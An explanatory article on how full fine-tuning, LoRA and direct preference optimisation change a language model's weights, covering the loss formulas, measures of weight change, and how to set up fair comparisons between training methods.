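# Where and how much full fine-tuning, LoRA and preference optimisation change a language model

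## What full fine-tuning, LoRA and DPO each train

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers arranged mostly in matrices. Developers first pretrain a base model on trillions of tokens of general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other.

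Full fine-tuning and LoRA differ in which weights training can change, while DPO specifies what the training should achieve. They are therefore not three rival methods, though papers and model descriptions often list them as if they were. DPO's counterpart is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. A difference between two versions of a model could come from the choice of weights or the choice of objective, so anyone studying what training did has to distinguish the two.

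### The weights that training can move

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their structure. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. Each token position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, through a series of blocks. Every block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small network applied at each position separately). Each layer reads the stream through one matrix multiplication and adds its result back through another, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last block, an output layer, also called the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

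Attention is the part of the model that carries information from one token position to another, and it has four matrices. The query and key projections together determine which earlier positions a token draws on. The value projection determines what information the token takes from them, and the output projection determines how that information enters the residual stream at the token's own position.

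*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the open OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-weight version has 32 blocks, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and an MLP width of 11,008. Each block has four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, which together hold 67 million weights, and an MLP with three matrices, which hold 135 million. Over the whole model, that makes about 2.1 billion attention weights and 4.3 billion MLP weights. The embedding matrix and the output layer, with a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, add about 0.4 billion each. The remaining weights are in the normalisation steps, which rescale vectors to keep training stable. A normalisation step on the residual path has only 4,096 weights, a negligible share of the total, but each of them acts on every token. OLMo 2 has no bias terms (constants added after a matrix multiplication),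 but many other models do, and training can change those too.

It helps to list which weights a run trains before asking where the model changed, because the run may have excluded some of them. A run that adapts only the attention matrices leaves the MLP weights exactly as they were. Because the configuration excluded the MLPs, their lack of change is not evidence about where the behaviour is located in the model.

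### The two objectives

SFT needs a prompt x and an example answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on. Write πθ for the model with weights θ. The loss for one example, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L(SFT) = − Σₜ log πθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in the example, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. The loss includes no examples of bad answers, so other continuations lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

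This formula doesn't specify how to combine examples of different lengths, so two runs described as "SFT on the same data" can have different objectives. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 10 tokens and one of 1,000. If the software averages over all 1,010 tokens, every token counts equally. If it averages within each answer first and then averages the two results, a token in the short answer counts 100 times as much as one in the long answer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) traced a gap in quality between their SFT models and models trained in other software largely to how examples were combined. They chose a plain sum over tokens, which weights all tokens equally.

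DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs a prompt with two answers. Its loss is

L(DPO) = − E log σ( β log [πθ(y_w | x) / πref(y_w | x)] − β log [πθ(y_l | x) / πref(y_l | x)] )

The symbols are these:

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l the rejected ("losing") one.
- πθ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y, which is the product of its token probabilities.
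- πref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that does not change during training.
- β is a positive constant that sets how strongly departures from the reference count. A value of 0.1 is common.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- E stands for the average over all pairs in the dataset.

At the first step the model normally equals its reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69 for every pair. After that, the loss for a given β depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the difference is 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the bracket becomes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

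The shape of this loss is less arbitrary than it looks. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model r(x, y) to human preferences and then trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus β times a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem, in which the best model gives each answer the probability

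π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the chance that a judge prefers y_w to y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Since Z depends on the prompt alone, it cancels in the subtraction, and what is left inside σ is the bracket in the DPO loss. The language model's own probabilities take the place of the reward model, and training no longer has to sample new answers. (The gradient of the loss pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, hardest on the pairs that the model orders wrongly.)

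A DPO model does not have to stay close to its reference model, even though πref appears in the loss. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, point out that the penalty for moving away from the reference is implicit. It holds at the optimal solution, but nothing enforces it during training. How far a given DPO run moved therefore has to be measured.

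The label "DPO" sometimes refers to a variant of the formula above. Lambert and colleagues trained the final Tülu 3 models with a length-normalised version, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer to offset human and model judges' tendency to favour long answers. Related methods change the formula more. Identity preference optimisation, in Raheja and Pochhi's notation, replaces −log σ(z) with (z − 1)², and simple preference optimisation drops the reference model. DPO's reference model also varies, since Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model when there is one and otherwise make a reference by training on the preferred answers.

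### The two choices of trainable weights

Full fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, calculates how a small change to each one would affect the loss, and updates them all.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed instead to leave each original matrix W₀ alone and to train two thin matrices beside it. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the model computes with

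W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The developer picks r, a small number such as 16, and α, a constant that scales the addition. B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so BA is zero and the model at step 0 is identical to the original. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor and the gradient for B contains A. With a random A, the first step changes only B, and A begins to change once B is nonzero.

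For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such as the attention matrices in OLMo 2 7B, full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 weights. LoRA at rank 16 trains 4,096 × 16 weights for B and 16 × 4,096 for A, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. This share is proportional to the rank, so rank 32 would double it. The reduction across a whole model can be far larger when LoRA skips most matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value projections of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, at rank 4, and the checkpoint (the file of saved weights) shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

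Although LoRA trains few parameters, it can change every weight in the matrix. Let ΔW, the weight change, be the matrix after training minus the matrix before. For LoRA, ΔW = (α/r)BA, which is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with, in general, no zero entries. Once a developer merges the adapter by adding ΔW to W₀ and saving the sum, all 16.8 million stored weights may differ from the originals. LoRA restricts the rank of ΔW, which is the number of independent directions it can write into. For any input vector, BA's contribution to the output is a mixture of the r columns of B. Full fine-tuning can produce a ΔW of any rank up to 4,096. A merged LoRA model has files of the same shape as a fully fine-tuned one, so if the documentation doesn't give the training method, the rank of ΔW is the best clue to it, though rounding in the saved weights makes the rank somewhat harder to determine.

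The factor α/r is easy to leave out. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 32 and α = 64, so the factor is 2, but it writes the change as BA in one place and as (α/r)BA in another. Omitting the factor doesn't affect a comparison of directions, but it would make a comparison of sizes with somebody else's model off by a factor of two.

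Hu and colleagues remark that LoRA is agnostic to the training objective, and this is the point on which much of the confusion turns. Either objective can go with either choice of trainable weights:

| | Every weight may move | Only a LoRA adapter may move |
|---|---|---|
| **SFT** (reproduce example answers) | Full SFT: ΔW may have any rank, in any part of the model | LoRA SFT: ΔW has rank r at most, and only in the adapted matrices |
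| **DPO** (prefer one answer to another) | Full DPO: same freedom for ΔW; the reference is a separate frozen copy of the model | LoRA DPO: same limits on ΔW; the original weights without the adapter can serve as the reference |

Many published comparisons of SFT and DPO use LoRA for both. Nikolich and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B with six objectives, including SFT and DPO, each time putting rank-32 adapters on the four attention matrices in each of the 36 layers. Training the same set of weights each time is the right way to isolate the effect of the objective. But the results describe SFT and DPO with updates limited to rank 32 and frozen MLPs, and it is an open question how much carries over to training without those limits. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) instead compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same tasks, including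 code and mathematics for LLaMA2-7B. It doesn't vary the objective, so its results provide little evidence about DPO. Comparing a fully fine-tuned SFT model with a LoRA DPO model is best avoided, because both the objective and the trainable weights differ, and measurements on those two models alone can't show which change caused a given difference.

### The usual order of training

In practice, SFT and DPO are more often used in sequence than as alternatives. Lambert and colleagues' Tülu 3 recipe starts from a base model (Meta's Llama 3.1) and applies SFT, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers to problems and is rewarded only when an automatic check finds the answer correct. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. For the 8-billion-weight model, the SFT data covered about 939,000 prompts and the DPO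 data about 271,000 pairs. Some of those pairs contain answers written by the SFT model, so the DPO data also depends on the SFT stage.

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all publish a checkpoint after each stage, so outsiders can subtract one checkpoint from the next and compare the model's behaviour before and after each stage. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, a study of how models respond to dialect, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled ten open lineages with every post-training stage public: four sizes of OLMo 2, two of Olmo 3, three Tülu models and Zephyr-7B.

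For the weights, though not for behaviour, the stages add up exactly:

W(final) − W(base) = ΔW(SFT) + ΔW(DPO) + ΔW(RLVR)

This holds only if each ΔW is measured from the checkpoint where that training run started, which is not always the obvious one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three lines of models. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) notes that the Instruct SFT run starts from the Think SFT checkpoint. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of Instruct SFT therefore gives the sum of the changes from two SFT runs, the first on about 2.3 million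 reasoning examples and the second on about 2.2 million mostly direct answers.

A single stage can also include several runs. Walsh and colleagues trained the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 with RLVR on a mixture of tasks, found that its score on school mathematics was lower than expected, and then ran two more rounds, each on a different mathematics dataset. The difference between its DPO checkpoint and its final checkpoint combines the changes from all three runs.

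### Describing the difference between two checkpoints

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's makes sense only if both models descend from the same pretrained model. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged axes, so rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two separately pretrained models therefore have no reason to share axes, and the difference between their weights is meaningless. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's axes, so ΔW is informative.

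A small example is enough to define the measures. Take a 2 × 2 weight change with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1).

The size of ΔW is usually given as its Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here that is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √10, or about 3.16. Matrices with more entries tend to have larger norms, so ‖ΔW‖ divided by ‖W₀‖ is better for comparing matrices of different dimensions.

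The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows what the change does. It writes any matrix as

ΔW = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term links an input direction v to an output direction u with a strength σ, the singular value (not the logistic function above). The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. In the example, the input (1, 1) produces the output (4, 0), and the input (1, −1) produces (0, 2). The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, so these are the singular directions. Both inputs have length √2, so the strengths are 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41.

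The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which here is two. The squared singular values, 8 and 2, add up to the squared norm, 10, so the stronger term accounts for 80% of it. That term is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). It has rank 1, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter could produce it exactly, with the column (2, 0) as B, the row (1, 1) as A and α/r = 1. It maps the input (1, −1) to zero because that input is at right angles to (1, 1), the term's input direction. A rank-1 update has no effect on inputs at right angles to its input direction, however large the update grows, which is one reason a large ΔW need not mean a large change in behaviour. In real models few singular values are exactly zero, so researchers often report an effective rank instead, which estimates how many of them matter.

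Cosine similarity compares the directions of two weight changes. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 for changes that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for perpendicular ones. The example has a cosine of 8/(√10 × √8) = 0.89 with its own stronger term, while the two terms have a cosine of 0 with each other. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so an update and its double have a cosine of 1, and the norm has to be reported as well. Two random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.05 between two real updates therefore means that they are close to perpendicular, but still far more alike than chance would make them.

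Shuttleworth and colleagues apply the same measure to single vectors. They decompose the whole weight matrix before and after training, and check whether each strong singular direction of the new matrix has a match in the old one. They compare directions by the absolute value of the cosine, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Decomposing ΔW alone describes what training added, while comparing the full matrices shows whether that addition was strong enough, relative to the existing weights, to give the matrix a new leading direction.

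## Setting up a fair comparison

A comparison of training methods can test either the recipes people use or the objectives themselves, and each needs a different set-up. In a comparison of recipes, SFT and DPO may each keep their usual data, learning rate and training length. To isolate the effect of the objective, meaning the loss function alone, the experimenter has to match everything else, or vary it and show that the result holds. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a difference between recipes cannot by itself be attributed to their objectives.

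*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) took the recipe approach and gave each objective settings from its recommended range, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) searched for the best settings for each method and chose learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. Tuning each method separately is a fair way to choose between them, but the resulting models differ twentyfold in learning rate as well as in objective, so a comparison of their weights will reflect both differences.

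### Starting checkpoint and trainable matrices

SFT and DPO usually start from different checkpoints, even when all other settings match, and the starting point affects how a model responds to training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pretrained 60-million-parameter OLMo models at various peak learning rates and then fine-tuned them on code. Models pretrained at a higher peak rate forgot less for the same amount learned, even where the higher rate had made the base model slightly worse. A gap between two methods that start from different base models may therefore come from pretraining. Training both base models with the same method is a simple way to check, because any gap that remains can't be due to the method.

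A mismatch can also occur within a single pipeline. For *WildTrace*, a benchmark for detecting training data, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained Olmo 3 7B with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Their SFT model starts from the base model, but their DPO run starts from the SFT model that the Allen Institute released. This doesn't harm their benchmark, but anyone who subtracted their SFT weights from their DPO weights would get the DPO change plus the difference between two SFT models, one of which had also been through the Think SFT run.

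The size of the measured weight change would reveal whether the wrong starting checkpoint had been used. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the common optimiser Adam rescales gradients so that each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. Adding up the learning rates of all the steps therefore gives a rough ceiling on how far any weight can move. The DPO run of Zhang and colleagues used 260,000 pairs in batches of 32, with a peak learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ that fell linearly. That makes about 8,100 steps and a ceiling near 0.004, if the optimiser was of the Adam type. A much larger measured change would suggest that the starting checkpoint was wrong.

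Differences in which matrices are trained are easier to spot, since a frozen matrix has a weight change of exactly zero. They matter most when comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA applied only to the attention matrices, because either the frozen matrices or the limited rank could explain the result.

### Number of steps and learning rate

The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes over them (epochs), divided by the batch size. Two runs on the same data for the same number of epochs can therefore differ greatly in steps if their batch sizes differ. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate and β as the original Olmo 3 Instruct DPO run and also trained for one epoch, but their batches were a quarter of the original's 128, so their run took four times as many steps.

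The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. It usually rises during a short warm-up and then falls, and the published figure is the peak. By convention, SFT and DPO use very different rates. The table gives the rates that Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3 and those that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports for its retraining of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2.

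| Model | SFT rate | DPO rate | SFT rate ÷ DPO rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 80 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 625 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ (two models, weights averaged) | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | about 700 to 1,400 |

Zhang and colleagues kept the Instruct learning rates, so their SFT and DPO rates also differ by a factor of 80. In the original Instruct recipe, SFT ran for more steps too, at least 3,400 (3.4 billion tokens in batches of a million) compared with about 2,000 for DPO. The peak rate multiplied by the number of steps is therefore at least 130 times larger for SFT. With settings like these, SFT would probably change the weights far more than DPO even if the choice of objective made no difference, so we can learn little about the objectives from the finding that it does.

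Developers have reasons for the low DPO learning rates. Ettinger and colleagues tried a range of rates and found that performance rose with the rate up to a point that depended on the task, then fell. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, over a grid of learning rates and values of β. For the 4-billion-weight model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points in Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head wins. The whole gain from DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it had started. The best rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat benchmarks and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for tests with fixed answers.

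It is also risky to copy a good setting from another experiment. When Mahadik and colleagues changed the preference dataset, the setting that was best on the old data became the worst in the shared grid for both the 8- and 14-billion-weight models. They ran each setting with one seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be noise, but 295 points is a large difference. The choice of setting can matter less on other tasks. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) varied the DPO learning rate and β on a paraphrase-detection task, always starting from the same SFT checkpoint, and found only modest effects.

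A fair comparison of β values must also account for the loss they are used in. Olmo 3 has β = 5, fifty times the common 0.1, but it uses the same length-normalised loss as Tülu 3, so for a 100-token answer the multiplier on each log-ratio is 0.05.

### A difference between methods that came largely from the settings

The result of a comparison can depend heavily on the learning rate. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran that comparison with other SFT settings. In the most striking case, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and measured the average change on five other tasks. The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which scores several of the model's own answers against one another.

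| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Change on MMLU (points) | Change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original settings | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| SFT, gentler settings | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | +11.95 | −1.22 |

With the original settings, SFT appears to destroy old abilities, but with the gentler ones it matches GRPO on both measures. The gentler run used a fifth of the learning rate but trained for eight times as many steps, because its batches were smaller. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison because the batch size stayed at 256. Lowering the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ reduced scores by less than a point on two competition mathematics tests. The instruction-following score was 68.9 at the lower rate and 54.4 at the higher one, compared with 73.9 for the base model.

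Better settings did not remove every difference between methods. For the 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on MMLU, Joshi and colleagues found that GRPO still gained more than the gentler SFT run (8.65 points against 6.23) and lost less elsewhere (0.09 against 2.72). They also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. After both methods were tuned for learning and retention, they performed similarly on science questions and tool use. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation was still clearly better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. A gap that remains after both methods are tuned is much better evidence about the methods than a gap measured without that tuning.

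Both methods in a comparison need to be tuned. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried five or six learning rates for a competing method and compared each with a single run of its own method. This guards against the new method looking better only because the other was badly tuned, but it doesn't show how sensitive the new method is to its learning rate.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the size of the weight change could serve as a warning sign of forgetting, but several measures of it looked much the same in runs with and without severe forgetting. Two models with equal ‖ΔW‖ may therefore have been trained quite differently.

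The random seed also causes differences between runs, because it sets the order of the examples and, for LoRA, the starting values of the matrix A. Joshi and colleagues ran three seeds per setting, and GRPO's gain on MMLU had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across them. The 0.18-point gap between GRPO and the gentler SFT run therefore can't be distinguished from noise, whereas the 33-point loss is far too large to be noise. A difference no larger than the spread between reruns of one method needs no further explanation. The number of reruns needed to estimate that spread depends on the measurement.

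### Low and high rates at the same training loss

A lower learning rate reduces forgetting partly because the model learns less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, controlled for this by comparing models that had fitted the training data equally well. They ran SFT at several learning rates on OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion weights. The training data were the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels. Every batch had 256 examples, and the learning rate stayed constant after 20 warm-up steps so that differences in schedule could not affect the results. They checked validation performance every 500 steps and stopped each run after three checks without improvement or at 30,000 steps. They measured general ability as average accuracy on six multiple-choice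 tests.

All the models lost some general ability. At any given training loss, those trained with higher learning rates had lost more, and their internal representations had moved further from the base model's. To measure this movement, Rofin and colleagues took the residual-stream vectors at one layer of the base model and of the fine-tuned model, found the k directions along which each set varied most, and averaged the angles between the two resulting subspaces. This mean principal angle is 0 for identical models and π/2 for subspaces at right angles.

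Their explanation comes from the first 100 steps. Along each update, the loss fell with diminishing returns as the step grew longer, while the angle grew roughly in proportion to the step. Larger steps therefore reach the same loss with more rotation of the representations as a side effect. For example, suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 1 unit, and a step twice as long lowers it by 0.15 and rotates them by 2. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three short steps and 3 units of rotation, or two long steps and 4 units.

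Starting from a later pretraining checkpoint had the same effect as raising the fine-tuning rate, which is another reason to use the same starting checkpoint for every run. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to sharpness, which is how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in its weights. Sharpness rose as the pretraining rate fell, but it is less certain that the falling rate caused the rise. When they continued pretraining a 3-billion-weight model for 2,000 steps with and without a falling rate, sharpness didn't rise in either run. The main result is also limited to small models and to SFT, and equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on new prompts. Still, it shows that one objective can produce different models from the same data at the same loss. An internal difference between an SFT model trained at 8 × 10⁻⁵ and a DPO model trained at 1 × 10⁻⁶ could therefore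 come from the learning rates.

Extra steps can make up for a lower learning rate when the aim is to reach a given loss. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned models of 6 million weights from English to Spanish and found that, at low rates, the steps needed to reach a fixed loss were inversely proportional to the rate. Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The steps needed to suppress the omitted rules in the output also grew as 1/rate, but the steps needed to erode the model's representation of those rules grew as 1/rate².

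This is because updates in a consistent direction add up to rate × steps, while random ones partly cancel and add up only to rate × √steps. Training at a tenth of the rate for ten times as many steps would therefore match the change in behaviour but bring the representations only a tenth of the way to the point where they erode. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay between the two kinds of change in a bilingual model, though they tested the exact scaling only on the grammar. If that scaling holds more widely, no choice of step count makes two learning rates fully equivalent.

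Training for too few steps at a low learning rate can even reverse the usual pattern and cause more forgetting than a higher rate. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base scored 40.5% on instruction following after one epoch at 1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 54.3% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 64.2% before training. The low-rate model also did worse on the mathematics it was learning. A second epoch closed much of the gap in mathematics but raised instruction following only to 41.6%. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) likewise found that a small fixed rate severely reduced performance on the new task. A low rate is therefore not a neutral default, and any comparison of forgetting should report how much each model learned.

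### Different objectives usually come with different data

SFT examples often come from people or from another model. DPO pairs often include answers that the model itself or a closely related model wrote, as in Tülu 3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, points out that SFT data can be arbitrarily far from what the model would write. If a DPO model stays closer to its starting point than an SFT model does, the objective may be responsible, or the data may have required less change.

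*RL's Razor* (2025) tested whether the training objective or the data's distance from the base model better explains forgetting in SFT and reinforcement learning. Across both methods, forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models on the new task, which measures how far their output probabilities differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relation. The test that separated the two explanations used a small image task, where the best labels for SFT could be calculated exactly. These were the labels closest to the base model among all those that solve the task. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so in that setting the data's distance from the base model mattered more than the objective.

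In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, however, gentler SFT runs kept old abilities while learning from answers that the model had not written, so distant data doesn't make forgetting inevitable. But the distance of the data is still a difference between the runs. The experimenter can check for it before training, with little compute, by comparing the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to the SFT answers and to the preferred DPO answers. If the two averages are far apart, the data differ in distance as well as in format.

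Only DPO uses rejected answers, so the closest match is to run SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs, as the medical study did. Running both methods once on answers from the starting model and once on answers from another model shows how much of the difference between SFT and DPO depends on the source of the answers.

### Specifications for the two comparisons

SFT and DPO losses are on different scales, so comparing the two at equal loss is meaningless. Models trained with different objectives have to be matched on a measure that applies to both, such as the score on the target task or the KL divergence from the starting model on a common set of prompts. LoRA and full fine-tuning can be compared at equal loss when they use the same objective.

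Full fine-tuning and LoRA should not use the same learning rate, because LoRA typically needs one about ten times higher. Marek and colleagues trained both at 1 × 10⁻⁵ and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. The difference could be due to the adapter or to a learning rate that suited only full fine-tuning.

| | To isolate the objective | To isolate the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | SFT and DPO | LoRA on chosen matrices, full training of the same matrices, and full training of every weight |
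| Starting checkpoint | One SFT model, which also serves as DPO's reference | One checkpoint for all runs |
| Examples | The same pairs, with SFT on the preferred answers; repeat with answers from another source | The same examples in the same order |
| Objective | The only intended difference | The same loss, including how it averages tokens and, for DPO, the same β |
| Trainable weights | The same matrices; for LoRA, also the same rank and α | The only intended difference |
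| Steps | The same batch size and number of steps, with checkpoints saved along the way | The same |
| Learning rate | The same range for both, wide enough to include the best rate of each; vary β as well | A separate range for each run, wide enough to include its best rate |
| Seeds | The same set of several seeds for each method | The same |
| Compare models at | Equal task score or equal KL divergence from the start | Equal training loss or equal task score |

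The sweep over learning rates takes the most compute, but it doesn't have to test every combination or train each one to the end. Joshi and colleagues describe a search that tests 4 settings instead of 21. Judged on learning and retention together, it found the best setting on two of their three tasks and came within 2.7 points of it on the other. For DPO, Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size, so an experimenter can drop the weakest settings early.

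## Measuring how many weights changed and by how much

The two basic measurements of a weight change are its relative norm and its update sparsity. The relative norm, ‖ΔW‖/‖W₀‖, is the size of the change divided by the size of the original matrix, so a value of 0.01 means the change is 1% as large as the original. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training. A sparse update doesn't make the model sparse, because the unchanged weights keep their old values, which are mostly nonzero.

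Two updates can match on one measure and differ widely on the other. Suppose every weight in a matrix has size 0.02, leaving rounding aside for now. If training moves 1% of the weights by 0.01 each, the relative norm is √(0.01 × 0.01²)/0.02 = 5% and the update sparsity is 99%. Moving every weight by 0.001 gives the same relative norm but a sparsity of zero. Moving every weight by 0.0001 also gives a sparsity of zero, but a relative norm of only 0.5%. A merged LoRA adapter typically produces this kind of dense but small change.

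Neither the number of weights that changed nor the size of the change measures how far the model's behaviour moved. On the small image task in *RL's Razor*, the KL divergence from the base model predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.58 for the largest singular value of the weight change and 0.34 for the sum of the absolute weight changes.

### Update sparsity in released models

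*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each training stage, and counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in Tülu 3 70B. SFT left only 6–15% unchanged in those two models and in Eurus-2 7B, a mathematics model.

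Mukherjee and colleagues found similarly high figures, from 68.5% to 96.0%, for other methods, including GRPO and PPO, which both train on answers that the model samples during training. They call all of these methods, including DPO, reinforcement learning, and later papers often cite the whole set as a finding about reinforcement learning. But the Tülu 3 figures are for DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so they need to be treated separately from the RLVR figures.

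The changes were spread across most of the model. In the DPO model, nearly all layers and matrices had similar sparsity, except the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The update matrices of Tülu 3 8B had on average 99.8% of the maximum rank. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that training modifies a small "subnetwork" that still spans almost the full space of each matrix, unlike a LoRA update.

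They then tested whether training only the weights that change would reproduce the result of ordinary training. After an ordinary DPO run on Tülu 3 8B, they noted which weights had changed. They repeated the run from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings, but set the gradients of the unchanged weights to zero at each step. The two models agreed on 94.0% of their weights to within 10⁻⁵, and on all of them to within 10⁻⁴. The restricted model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests and the ordinary one 40.3. The same experiment with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, gave 90.5% agreement and mathematics scores of 72.2 for the restricted model and 69.8 for the ordinary one.

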